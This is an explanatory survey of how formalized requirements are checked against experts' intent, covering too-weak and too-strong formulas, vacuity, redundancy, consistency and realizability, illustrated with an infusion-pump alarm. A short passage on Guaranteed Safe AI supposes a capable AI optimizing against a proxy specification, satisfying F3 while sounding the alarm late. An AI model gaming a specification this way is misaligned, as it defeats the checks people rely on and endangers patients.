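# Checking that formalized requirements match what experts meant

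## What does it mean for a formula to match what an expert meant?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program, a railway signalling network or the controller of a medical pump, behaves as it should. Before anyone can prove anything about the system, someone has to write down what "as it should" means as a formula in a logic that a machine can process. Both the formula and the act of writing it are called formalization. The starting point is usually a sentence in a requirements document, often written by someone who knows pumps or trains much better than logic. A misformalization is a well-formed formula whose meaning differs from what the requirement's author intended.

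A proof does not protect against this, because it shows only that the system satisfies the formula. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, warn that verification "can succeed while checking the wrong specification entirely".

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In *Validation Obligations*, Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021) define verification as checking whether we build the software right, and validation as checking whether we build the right software. The glossary in *Software is infrastructure* (2025) applies validation to the whole product, which has to fulfil its intended purpose. This section needs a narrower sense, in which verification checks a system against a formula and validation checks a formula against intent. Mashkoor and colleagues complain that users of formal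 methods have neglected validation and usually postpone it until they have a model they can run, so that mistakes in the requirements surface near the end of a project.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle, or source of right answers, for a specification. Lahiri (2024) had already stated in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user intended.

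In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a formula as a set, which makes the question easier to think about. Let [φ] be the set of behaviours that a formula φ allows, and let I be the set of behaviours that the expert would accept. The formula matches the intent exactly when [φ] = I. For many logics, a program can compare [φ] with [ψ], the set for a second formula ψ, because both formulas are written down. No program can compare [φ] with I, however long it runs, because only the expert knows I. The expert could write I down in logic, but that would produce another formalization that needs validating.

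A program can use only pieces of I, such as the expert's verdict on a single case or a property the expert is sure of. Even this assumes that I exists in full, which may not be true. An expert asked about an alarm that comes half a second late, for example, may have to decide on the spot whether that is acceptable.

### Too weak and too strong

A formula fails to match what the expert meant if it is too weak, allowing some behaviour the expert would reject ([φ] ⊄ I), or too strong, forbidding some behaviour the expert would accept (I ⊄ [φ]). *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2010) uses nearly the same terms, "too weak" and "too strict", for European railway specifications.

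Dai and colleagues discuss a programming exercise that shows both errors. A function has to return the largest position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if the list has no such position. A formula that always permits −1 is too weak, because a program that always returns −1 would pass. A formula that leaves out the −1 case is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer for a list that never decreases.

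The terms "sound" and "complete" can have opposite meanings in different papers. Dai and colleagues call a formula sound if it is not too weak and complete if it is not too strong. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, meaning it is not too strong, and complete if it rejects the invalid ones, meaning it is not too weak.

When a requirement is too strong, a good design fails verification, and whoever investigates the failure starts to suspect the formula. A requirement that is too weak is harder to notice because it lets a bad design pass, which gives nobody a reason to check the formula.

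### Formulas about time

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events, and engineers use temporal logic to express them. One version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats one run of a system as a trace, an infinite sequence of states. In the traces below, braces list what is true in each state, { } is a state in which nothing listed is true, and the last state shown repeats forever. The definitions follow *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022).

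- G x ("always"): x holds in every state from now on. The trace {x}, {x}, {x} satisfies it, and one state without x would break it.
- F x ("eventually"): x holds at least once, now or later. The trace { }, { }, {x}, { } satisfies it.
- X x ("next"): x holds in the next state. The trace { }, {x}, { } satisfies it.
- x U y ("until"): y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before that point. The trace {x}, {x}, {y}, { } satisfies it. A trace with x forever and never y does not.

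The arrow in p → a is the "if … then" of logic, so the formula is false only when p is true and a is false. It is easy to forget that a formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state of the trace.

### One alarm, five formulas

Hall and Eiers give this requirement for a medical device: "If bolus is active and infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm shall activate." A bolus is a single measured dose of fluid that a pump delivers to the patient. Let p stand for the trigger (bolus active and volume above 400 mL) and a for the alarm. Suppose the expert behind the requirement wants the alarm to activate at once or, at the latest, in the controller's next step. The five candidate formulas below run from strictest to loosest.

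| Formula | In plain words | A run it allows but the formula above it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| F1 = G(p → a) | Whenever the trigger holds, the alarm is on in that same step | (strictest) |
| F2 = G(p → (a ∨ X a)) | Whenever the trigger holds, the alarm is on in that step or the next | { }, {p}, {p, a}, { } |
| F3 = G(p → F a) | After every trigger the alarm comes, however long the wait | {p}, { }, { }, { }, {a}, { } |
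| F4 = F p → F a | If the trigger ever occurs, the alarm sounds at some time, perhaps only before the trigger | {a}, { }, {p}, { } |
| F5 = p → F a | If the trigger holds in the very first step, the alarm sounds at some time | { }, {p}, { } |

F2 is the intended formula. F1 is too strong because it rules out a pump whose alarm comes one step after the trigger. F3, F4 and F5 are too weak, each weaker than the last. Under F3, a pump may sound its alarm a week late. Under F4, a single beep during Monday's self-test is enough, however many overdoses follow in the run. Under F5, a pump that starts up idle never has to sound an alarm.

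Each of the five formulas allows a set of runs contained in the next formula's set, but real candidates often don't form such a chain. For example, if someone mistakenly raises the limit in F1 to 500 mL, the resulting formula is both too weak and too strong, because it allows silence at 450 mL and forbids a one-step delay at 550 mL.

Hall and Eiers' own formula for this sentence is an implication between the values of three variables at one instant, with no reference to time. If the controller has to satisfy it at every instant, it amounts to F1. Whether that is right depends on how soon the alarm must follow, which the sentence leaves out. Their benchmark comes from a published case study, *The Hemodialysis Machine* (2016), on a device that cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure. The closest requirement there is that the software must stop the blood flow as well as raise an alarm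 once the infused saline exceeds 0.4 litres, but it has no deadline either. Several neighbouring requirements include times, such as pressure above a limit for more than 3 seconds or no blood flow for more than 120 seconds, but these set how long the fault must last before it counts, not how soon the alarm must follow.

### Where misformalizations come from

The missing deadline is a case of ambiguous text, probably the most familiar source of trouble. The sentence fits F1, F2 and F3 about equally well, so whoever formalizes it has to choose. Sometimes a tool makes the choice. NASA's FRET lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English with an optional field for timing. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, note that when an engineer leaves this field empty, FRET fills in "eventually", which gives a formula close to F3. One of their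 requirements for an aircraft engine is that if sensors are faulty while the controller is tracking the pilot's commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives. The requirement has no timing, so under FRET's default the controller may do so at any later time.

Finding out what timing experts mean takes conversation. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of requirements for a robot that helps people dress, also reports this. For the engine controller, an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in ordinary language, and Farrell and colleagues ended up with 42 in FRET after talking to the experts and going through the test cases.

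Small words are ambiguous too. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) distinguishes two readings of "if": an implication, which leaves open what happens when the condition is false, and an equivalence, which rules out the consequence in that case. All five alarm formulas use the implication, so they allow an alarm that never stops ringing. That is defensible if the machine has many other reasons to sound an alarm, but if the expert meant "if and only if", even F2 is too weak. Lahiri's example of ambiguity is a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both.

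In other cases the text is clear, but the formalizer misunderstands an operator. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. The students got 47% wrong in each of the two later rounds for which the paper gives rates, and the researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, got 28% wrong. The most common error was a missing G. F5 is F3 without the G, and it looks almost the same but does not cover any trigger after the first step. Rereading may not reliably catch such errors, since people in the experiment reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) judged formal specifications correctly only 45% of the time on average.

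A formula can also be wrong only at a boundary value. "Exceeds 400 mL" means > 400, so a formalizer who writes ≥ 400 changes the verdict when the volume is exactly 400 mL. Hall and Eiers give the example of a permitted temperature range for dialysis fluid, from 33 to 40 °C. When a language model formalized this range repeatedly, some versions included both endpoints, some excluded both, and some excluded 33 but included 40.

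A formula can also lack an assumption that the expert never thought to state. Suppose the expert takes for granted that an alarm, once on, stays on until a nurse acknowledges it. F2 would be too weak for this expert, because it allows an alarm that is on only at every second step while the trigger lasts. An unstated assumption about the surroundings has the opposite effect. If the expert was thinking only of a pump with power, F2 is too strong, because it also rules out a pump that falls silent when unplugged.

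I think the worst source of mismatch is wrong vocabulary, where the operators and numbers are right but a symbol does not measure what the expert has in mind. Logic alone cannot detect this kind of error.

In the alarm example, the symbol is "volume", and the expert cares about how much saline has entered the patient. The case study suggests inferring volume from the pump's rotations, but the inferred volume can differ from the amount the patient received if, say, the tubing slips or leaks. F2 would then be correct about the pump's counter but wrong about the patient, and nobody could find the error by working on the formula alone.

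Matching the expert's intent doesn't help if the expert is mistaken. If 400 mL is a dangerous limit, F2 can match the intent perfectly and the patient is no safer. Cimatti and colleagues point out that when a check finds a problem, the fault may be in the formalization or in the original requirement, and someone has to inspect the evidence to find out which.

### Why the question has become pressing

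For decades, specialists wrote most formalizations slowly and by hand, often with the domain expert available to consult. Language models now write many of them. Lahiri argues that they should, because programmers increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review, which leaves checkable specifications as the only scalable way to make sure the code does what the user wanted. But then the same kind of model writes both the code and the specification used to judge it.

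Dai and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5, a model from 2025, wrote contracts for short Python exercises. Contracts are conditions that a program can check as it runs. Of the contracts that raised no false alarm on the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every deliberately broken version. Newer models may well do better, but an engineer cannot use a lower error rate to identify which formulas are wrong.

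More ambitious plans depend on the same step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A verifier checks the AI against a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings) and a safety specification (a description of which effects are acceptable). If the specification is wrong, an AI could pass this check and still have unacceptable effects.

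They acknowledge that such specifications are routine to write for automated controllers but much harder to write for something like "never give harmful advice". Engineers can often substitute a proxy that is easier to define, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against it, so the specification may have to be very accurate. The alarm is a small example. F2 and F3 agree on every pump with well-meaning designers, because those pumps sound the alarm promptly, but a system that searches for the easiest way to satisfy F3 could sound it late.

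Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help produce such specifications by criticizing proposed ones and generating cases on which two candidate specifications differ.

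## How can a solver tell that a requirement holds for the wrong reason?

A model checker is a program that checks whether every run of a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula. Suppose an engineer gives it a model of the infusion pump in which the pump can never deliver more than 350 mL. The trigger p requires more than 400 mL, so p is never true, and all five alarm formulas, F1 to F5, hold. They would also hold if the pump had no alarm.

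A requirement holds vacuously when the situation it governs never arises. This can be harmless, as when the reservoir is too small for the volume to reach the trigger level. But if the model stores the volume in litres and the formula still compares it with 400, the trigger is also unreachable, and the proof succeeds despite the unit error.

A model checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the formula, when a check fails. Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015) point out in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* that it gives no reason when a check succeeds. The engineer can find out whether the trigger ever occurs by running a second check, on G ¬p ("the trigger never occurs"). If that passes too, the first result is no evidence that the alarm works.

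### Parts that make no difference

A formula can also hold for the wrong reason when its trigger does occur. Suppose the pump's alarm beeps once a minute, whatever the patient receives. F3 = G(p → F a) holds because a beep always follows the trigger, but it would also hold for any other trigger.

Let ψ be a subformula of a formula φ, meaning a part of φ that is itself a formula. By Barnat and colleagues' definition, ψ does not affect φ in a model K if replacing ψ with any other formula leaves the verdict on φ unchanged. K satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and at least one subformula of φ does not affect φ in K.

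There are infinitely many possible replacements for ψ, but if ψ occurs only once, testing one is enough. The one to test depends on the polarity of ψ. An occurrence is positive if it is under an even number of negations (including zero) and negative if the number is odd. Since p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q, anything to the left of an arrow is under one additional negation. Replacing a positive occurrence with false, or a negative one with true, produces the strictest formula that any replacement could. If the model satisfies that formula, it satisfies all the others, so ψ makes no difference to whether the requirement holds.

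In F3, a is positive and p is negative. The trigger p is a conjunction of b (bolus active) and v (volume above 400 mL), so the test can also be applied to each separately.

| Replacement in F3 | Result | In plain words | A pump that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a by false | G ¬p | The trigger never occurs | One that stops at 350 mL |
| p by true | G F a | The alarm keeps sounding, again and again | One that beeps every minute |
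| v by true | G(b → F a) | An alarm follows every bolus | One that beeps at the end of each bolus |
| b by true | G(v → F a) | An alarm follows any volume above 400 mL | One that ignores whether a bolus is active |

A pass in the first row (G ¬p) is more worrying than one in the second (G F a). If every state of a run were picked at random, the trigger would almost surely occur at some point, and the alarm would almost surely keep recurring. So G ¬p passes only if something in the model prevents the trigger, whereas we would expect an alarm with a daily self-test to satisfy G F a.

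A failure in this test also lets an expert inspect an example of the requirement being met. The counterexample to G ¬p is a run in which the trigger occurs, and because the model satisfies F3, an alarm follows in that run.

### How often it happens

Hardware engineers encountered this problem first. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski credit Beatty and Bryant with noticing it, under the name antecedent failure (the antecedent is the "if" part of an implication), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (2011). In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh of IBM's Haifa research laboratory published an efficient method for detecting vacuity, followed by a journal version in 2001. They reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always indicated a real problem.

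The figure does not separate problems in the specification from problems in the design or in the model of the design's surroundings, so it is not a rate of misformalization. It also comes from one company's experience with first runs, when a model is likely to have the most mistakes.

The IBM method worked on a restricted class of formulas. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2002, based on a 1999 conference paper), Kupferman and Vardi made the definition stricter by asking whether every subformula affects the truth of the specification. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi objected that this left open whether the closer examination was practical or useful. They called a property vacuous if it holds and can be strengthened without failing, which is the test in the table above.

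Verification tools still use the idea. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a guide to a tool for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), describes a rule that begins by assuming something about the token balance of address zero. The contract aborts when anyone asks for that balance, so the assumption rules out every starting state and the rule passes whatever it asserts. The tool's vacuity check adds the assertion "false" to the end of each rule. If a rule still passes, no input reaches its assertions. Certora adds that the cause is often a combination of assumptions rather than a single bad one.

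### Checking before there is a system

These checks need a model, and many requirements are written long before one exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, therefore look for vacuity in the formula alone. They call a formula φ inherently vacuous if it has a subformula ψ such that φ is equivalent to ∀x. φ[ψ ← x], which requires φ to hold whatever values a new symbol x takes in place of ψ. For example, G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant) requires that a grant eventually follow whether or not the system is busy. This is equivalent to G F grant, so "busy" has no effect on the requirement.

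Testing one occurrence at a time, as in the table for F3, can miss an idle part. The formula (wait ∧ busy) ∨ (wait ∧ ¬busy) is equivalent to "wait", so "busy" is idle. But replacing only the first "busy" with false, or only the second with true, gives a stricter formula, so each one seems to matter. We can see that "busy" is idle only by replacing both with the same value. Other formulas need their occurrences tested separately, so Fisman and colleagues offer a family of definitions instead of a single best one.

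A second natural definition calls a formula φ inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the first definition, even though it allows a different subformula to be idle in each system. If every subformula matters in some system that satisfies φ, those systems can be combined into one that can start in any of them. The combined system satisfies φ, and every subformula matters in it, so it does not satisfy φ vacuously.

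A solver can perform the test by checking whether φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x] is satisfiable, meaning that some run makes it true. If no run does, ψ is idle. In the worst case, the test needs no more resources than checking satisfiability does.

The test catches some plausible beginners' errors. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* gives the example "If signal error is asserted, it will remain asserted forever", which a novice might write as G(error → (error U error)). An until is satisfied as soon as its right-hand side is true, and here that side is already true whenever error is asserted, so the formula holds in every run and requires nothing. In another example, the intended rule is that if no grant comes one cycle after a request, none may come two cycles after it. The novice puts the negation in the wrong place and writes G ¬(req → X(¬grant → X grant)), which requires a request in every step and rules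 out all grants from the second step on. The test flags this formula because its last "grant" makes no difference, so vacuity can reveal a formula that is far too strong as well as one that requires nothing.

Often a formula is fine alone but becomes vacuous when combined with others. Post and colleagues describe two requirements for a car. The first says that if someone holds down a button for more than 5 seconds, an assistance function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds. The second says that no press of the button ever lasts more than 3 seconds. A system can meet both, but only because the first requirement's condition never occurs. They suggest limiting the second requirement to the time before startup.

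Post and colleagues tried their check on more than 200 requirements from ten components of Bosch automotive projects. It proved eight components free of vacuity, found one vacuity in another and could not handle the last. That looks very different from IBM's 20%, but the Bosch check used no system model, so it could not detect errors in a model. Post and colleagues also expect manual reviews to resolve most vacuities.

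### Three queries for a solver

A requirement is redundant when the other requirements already imply it. When there is no model, Barnat and colleagues treat redundancy as the counterpart of vacuity, with the remaining requirements taking the place of the system. For conditional requirements, Hall and Eiers express the whole audit as a few queries. In these queries, pᵢ is the trigger of requirement i, qᵢ is its required response, C stands for background facts such as "volume is never negative", and R stands for all the other requirements together.

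| Question | Formula for the solver | If no solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Can the trigger occur? | C ∧ pᵢ | The requirement is vacuous |
| Can anything violate the requirement? | C ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | It forbids nothing that C allows |
| Does it add anything to the others? | C ∧ R ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | It is redundant |

For the alarm requirement, the solver might return an active bolus and a volume of 401 mL for the first query, and the same state with the alarm off for the second. If C also contained "volume is at most 350 mL", the first query would have no solution. If R contained "the alarm is on whenever the volume exceeds 300 mL", the first two queries would have solutions but the third would not, because a pump that satisfies the stricter rule can't violate the looser one.

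Each query adds conditions to the previous one, so a requirement that fails one query also fails every later one. The third query is informative only if the other requirements do not contradict each other, since a contradictory set implies everything.

The same check works for requirements about time, which are written as temporal formulas. F3 can be violated because its negation, F(p ∧ G ¬a), is satisfied by a run in which the trigger occurs and no alarm sounds then or later. Barnat and colleagues also add a requirement that at least one run reach the trigger, so that vacuity shows up as a conflict. They try this on two rules about a signal. Under the first, a signal that is on stays on in the next step; under the second, it goes off. A system can satisfy both by never turning the signal on. When at least one run must turn it on, the solver reports a conflict.

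### What a flagged requirement means

*Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) compares a vacuous requirement to dead code, because removing it would change nothing. The paper adds that the requirement may be unnecessary, or other requirements may wrongly be keeping it from applying, but the solver gives the same answer in both cases.

In the dialysis requirements that Hall and Eiers checked, every trigger could occur and every requirement could be violated, but 2 of the 64 were redundant. One of the two puts the machine into bypass, which cuts the filter off from the dialysis fluid, when the fluid's conductivity goes beyond permissible limits. Another requirement says the conductivity must stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. If the solver assumes this is always true, the bypass requirement never applies. Deleting the bypass requirement would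 still be a bad idea, because bypass is the protection when the conductivity does go wrong. The redundancy arises because the conductivity requirement states a target as if it were a guarantee. Hall and Eiers call redundancy "a review signal rather than a verdict".

The 350 mL pump may be a similar case. If a mechanical stop enforces the limit and the alarm is there in case the stop fails, the alarm requirement should be vacuous in a model where the stop always works. The remedy is to let the stop fail in the model and check again.

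In a specification for landing an aeroplane, Barnat and colleagues found that one assumption, that a plane which is not landing is not at height zero, followed from two others: that a plane which is not landing flies faster than 200 mph, and that a plane is on the ground only at 200 mph or less. They removed the redundant assumption, which is logically harmless. But the first of the two assumptions that imply it looks too strong, because it would count a plane parked at the gate as landing. A reviewer who only deletes what the solver marks as redundant would miss this possible error.

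Redundancy can also be deliberate and temporary. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant, but they do not conclude that the nine should be removed. If two rules contain the same requirement for two operating modes, and the system is always in one of those modes, the mode makes no difference. The designer may still want to keep the rules separate because a later version will treat the modes differently.

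### What gets through

None of these checks involves the expert, and the alarm formulas show why that is a limitation. Suppose an ordinary pump starts idle, and its alarm is on in every step when a bolus is active and the volume is above 400 mL, and only then. The pump is therefore silent during small boluses and during slow infusions that pass 400 mL without a bolus. All five formulas hold for this pump.

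The vacuity test correctly flags F5. F5 lacks the G, so it applies only to the first step. The pump is idle then and there is no trigger, so the alarm part makes no difference. Catching this error is valuable because a missing G was the most common mistake in the experiment by Greenman and colleagues.

It also flags F2, the formula the expert wants. F2 allows the alarm to come one step late, but this pump never uses the extra step, so the X a in F2 does not affect whether the formula holds. F1, F3 and F4 pass without a flag.

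A misspelled name can also go undetected. If one requirement refers to "armidle" where the others have "arm_idle", a solver treats the two as unrelated signals, and all three queries may reveal no problem. Vuotto (2018), in *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, proposes a separate check for this, which links requirements that share a variable and reports the smallest group with no link to the rest.

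F3 does at least as well when checked without a model. Its trigger can occur, a pump can violate it, and none of its parts is redundant. One variant in the framework of Fisman and colleagues, which checks whether a stricter version would still be satisfiable, does flag F3, but it also flags the other four formulas, including F2. F3 passes the vacuity test even for a pump that sounds its alarm a week late, as long as the trigger sometimes occurs and the alarm is not always going off for other reasons, because every part of F3 affects whether it holds. F3's fault is that it has no deadline, and replacing its existing parts cannot reveal that.

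## Can the requirements be met together by a real system?

Requirements that pass every check for vacuity and redundancy can still conflict. Suppose the pump's designers add a rule for technicians: "in maintenance mode the alarm stays silent." If m stands for maintenance mode, the rule becomes M = G(m → ¬a). The strictest alarm formula, F1 = G(p → a), requires the alarm at every step of an overrun, that is, whenever the trigger p holds.

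A set of requirements is consistent if at least one run satisfies all of them. To check this, a solver joins the formulas with "and" and searches for a run that makes the combined formula true. For F1 and M, it could return the run {p, a}, {m}, { }, in which maintenance starts one step after the overrun, so the two requirements are consistent.

But the alarm controller doesn't decide when a technician starts maintenance. If that happens during an overrun, F1 requires the alarm to be on and M requires it to be off. A set of requirements is realizable if some system can satisfy all of them whatever its environment does, so F1 and M are not realizable together.

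The two properties are easy to confuse. Vuotto, for example, asks whether a system can satisfy all the requirements at once, but uses a satisfiability check, which shows only that a suitable run exists.

### A game against the environment

Realizability is usually explained as a game with infinitely many steps. In each step, the environment sets the inputs, and then the system responds by setting the outputs. The system wins if the resulting run satisfies every requirement. For the alarm controller, p and m are inputs and a is the only output, so the environment is everything outside the controller: the patient, the technician, and the pump's motor and sensors.

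A strategy is a rule that determines the system's outputs using only what has happened so far. The requirements are realizable exactly when some strategy satisfies them for every possible sequence of inputs.

Neither F1 nor M connects one step to another, so we can look at a single step.

| Trigger p | Maintenance m | What the alarm may do |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | be on or off |
| yes | no | be on |
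| no | yes | be off |
| yes | yes | neither |

The requirements are consistent if the alarm has a permitted move in at least one row, and realizable if it has one in every row. For one step, consistency is written in logical notation as ∃p ∃m ∃a [(p → a) ∧ (m → ¬a)], and realizability as ∀p ∀m ∃a [(p → a) ∧ (m → ¬a)].

All five alarm formulas are unrealizable together with M, even those with a looser deadline or none. To violate F2, which allows one step of delay, the environment has to keep the pump in maintenance mode for two steps instead of one. To violate F3, which has no deadline, it has to keep the pump there forever.

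### Finding the conflict

When the system cannot win, the environment has a counterstrategy, which *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes as a way to react to the system's outputs that forces a violation. For F1 and M, the environment needs only one move, which is to start maintenance during an overrun.

That move is also a question for the expert, who may never have thought about the case. Each answer leads to a different repair.

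| The expert's answer | Repair |
|---|---|
| The alarm has to sound anyway | Weaken M to G((m ∧ ¬p) → ¬a) |
| The alarm has to stay silent | Weaken F1 to G((p ∧ ¬m) → a) |
| It can't happen, because the pump refuses to enter maintenance mode during a bolus | Add the assumption G ¬(p ∧ m) |

Counterstrategies for larger specifications are harder to read because they branch on everything the system might do. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents a specification language whose tools compress a counterstrategy into a smaller diagram with notes on how it forces the violation. Engineers can also play against the counterstrategy step by step.

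Another way to locate the fault is to find an unrealizable core, a set of requirements that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. If F1 and M were among fifty harmless requirements, the core would be just those two. The simplest method is to remove requirements one at a time and put one back only if removing it makes the rest realizable. This works because adding a requirement on the system can never make an unrealizable set realizable.

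A specification can have several cores. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) gives the example of a lift in a three-storey building that must keep visiting every floor but must not move up unless someone has pressed a button. If nobody ever presses one, the lift gets stuck. This specification has six cores, and the rule against moving up is the only requirement that appears in all six, so an engineer who wants to repair the specification by weakening a single requirement has to choose that one.

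Maoz and Shalom also examined 40 unrealizable specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots. On average, a core contained about 5 of a specification's roughly 25 requirements. More than one core appeared in 28 of the 40 specifications, so an engineer who repairs the first conflict will often find another. Maoz and Shalom did not test whether cores help people understand what went wrong.

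In *Plenty to FRET About*, one requirement for a dressing robot conflicts with two others. Under the first, the robot must confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Under the other two, if speech commands are incomplete or background noise is overpowering, the robot must use several modes of communication before it confirms. If a command is risky and incomplete, the robot can't do both.

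The proposed revision says that when there is ambiguity or risk, the robot must use several modes before confirming. This removes the conflict, but it no longer requires the robot to confirm, so a robot that never confirms anything would satisfy it. Revising requirements to make them realizable can easily make one of them too weak.

### Six teams and a microwave oven

Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015) learned how much the difference matters from a graduate software architecture class, which they describe in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*. Six teams of four students specified the software for a simple microwave oven, with one component for the heating element and another for the display. They had to formalize each component's requirements and use them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven.

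All six teams completed the proofs, but only one had written component requirements that anyone could implement. The proofs took the component requirements as premises. If those premises contradict each other for some input, anything can be proved from them, including that the oven is safe.

One team required the remaining time to fall in every step while the oven was cooking. It also required the time to stay the same if the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. These requirements conflict when the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody is pressing a button. AGREE, the tool the students used, already had a consistency check, but it missed the conflict because both requirements can be met as long as that situation never comes up.

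Gacek and colleagues later ran a realizability check on the six teams' display requirements. The check found four sets unrealizable and gave no result for the other two within 1,000 seconds. They also describe a conflict in one of those two sets, which fits their count of one successful team.

Results from a class of 24 students don't show how often professionals make this mistake, but the same researchers found unrealizable component requirements in two of their own large projects, a flight control system and an infusion pump. They also warn that engineers who want to complete a proof may change component requirements until nobody can implement them. Stronger component guarantees make the proof for the whole system easier, which pushes engineers towards requirements that are too strong.

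### Conflicts that depend on timing

Some requirements conflict only after certain events have happened at certain times. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) give an example with two requirements:

- After a request, the system must respond 3 to 4 time units later.
- After a repair signal, the system must wait 5 time units and then give no response for 3 time units.

Suppose the repair signal comes at time 0 and a request at time 3. The response is due at time 6 or 7, but the system must stay silent at times 5, 6 and 7. At time 3 the system has not yet broken either requirement, but it can no longer avoid breaking one.

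A set of requirements is real-time consistent if every finite run that has not yet broken a requirement can continue forever without breaking one. Ordinary consistency requires only that at least one run satisfies all the requirements. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski introduced real-time consistency in 2011.

Real-time consistency does not imply realizability or follow from it, so it cannot be ranked between consistency and realizability. F1 and M are unrealizable, but they are real-time consistent because any run that has broken neither can continue with no further overruns. Conversely, if the system in the example could control when a repair starts, the two requirements in that example would be realizable, because the system could avoid the dead end by never starting a repair. They would still be real-time inconsistent.

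The check takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for checks that need less. One of these, partial consistency, covers two requirements at a time. For situations in which both could be broken in the next step and each could be satisfied separately, it tests whether a single run can satisfy both. In practice, the tool also limits the length of the runs it examines.

Jéron and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of requirements for a factory system in which a carriage and an arm move objects. On the largest set, with 29 requirements, their algorithm for real-time consistency took 5,311 seconds and the partial check took 138. On a set of 18, however, the partial check was slower and missed the one inconsistency that the other algorithm found.

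Checking only some of the requirements can also report conflicts that don't exist in the full set. If a third requirement rules out any request during the 5 time units after a repair signal, the conflict in the example disappears. Jéron and colleagues therefore test each conflict they find in a subset against the remaining requirements. If the run that leads to the conflict violates one of these, they add that requirement to the subset and search again.

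### What the check costs

In the worst case, deciding realizability for full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The function 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion at n = 5 and a 309-digit number at n = 10.

Many tools therefore accept only a fragment of LTL called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1). Under a GR(1) specification, the system must meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. Both assumptions and guarantees can take three forms: conditions on the first state, rules relating each state to the next, and conditions that must hold again and again. F1, F2 and M fit this form directly. F3 does not, but a tool can add a variable that records whether an alarm is still due after a trigger, and require that the variable be false again and again.

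*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) gives the complexity of GR(1) as singly exponential, while *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement* calls it polynomial. The two statements are compatible if the polynomial is in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million states.

Numbers without a fixed range, such as a volume in millilitres, make the problem undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer every case. Gacek and colleagues' method looks for a number n such that every permitted run of n steps can continue for one more step, whatever valid input comes next. If this holds for runs from the permitted starting states and from any other state, the requirements are realizable.

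If a run from a starting state gets stuck, the tool reports it as a counterexample. The report can be a false alarm, because a better system might have avoided getting stuck. Gacek and colleagues checked all seven "unrealizable" results in their case studies by hand and found no false alarms.

| Tool | What engineers write | What the tool computes |
|---|---|---|
| FRET, using the model checker Kind2 | Requirements in restricted English | Whether each group of related requirements is realizable |
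| AGREE, using the model checker JKind | Assumptions and guarantees for components, including numbers | "Realizable", a run that gets stuck, or "unknown" |
| Spectra | GR(1) specifications, with shorthand for common patterns | A working controller or, if none exists, a core and a counterstrategy |
| slugs | GR(1) specifications | A working controller, if one exists |

Researchers used FRET to check 117 requirements for the dressing robot. They divided the requirements into six categories and checked each category separately, so they could not find conflicts between categories. In the safety category, Kind2 crashed on one group of requirements, timed out on two and found four unrealizable. In those four, the violation occurred in the first state because nobody had specified how the robot starts. FRET also ignores probabilities in this check, so it treats a requirement that must hold "with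 probability above 0.9" as one that must always hold.

### What a failed check means

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not where. Gacek and colleagues found a clear misformalization in the infusion pump's requirements. One English requirement sets the flow to zero in two of the pump's modes. Another says that during a serious hazard the flow must never exceed the "keep vein open" rate, a trickle that keeps the line usable. A pump can satisfy both by stopping the flow, since zero is below the trickle rate. But the formula for the second requirement set the flow equal to the trickle rate instead of at or below it, so it conflicted with the first whenever a serious hazard occurred in one of the two modes.

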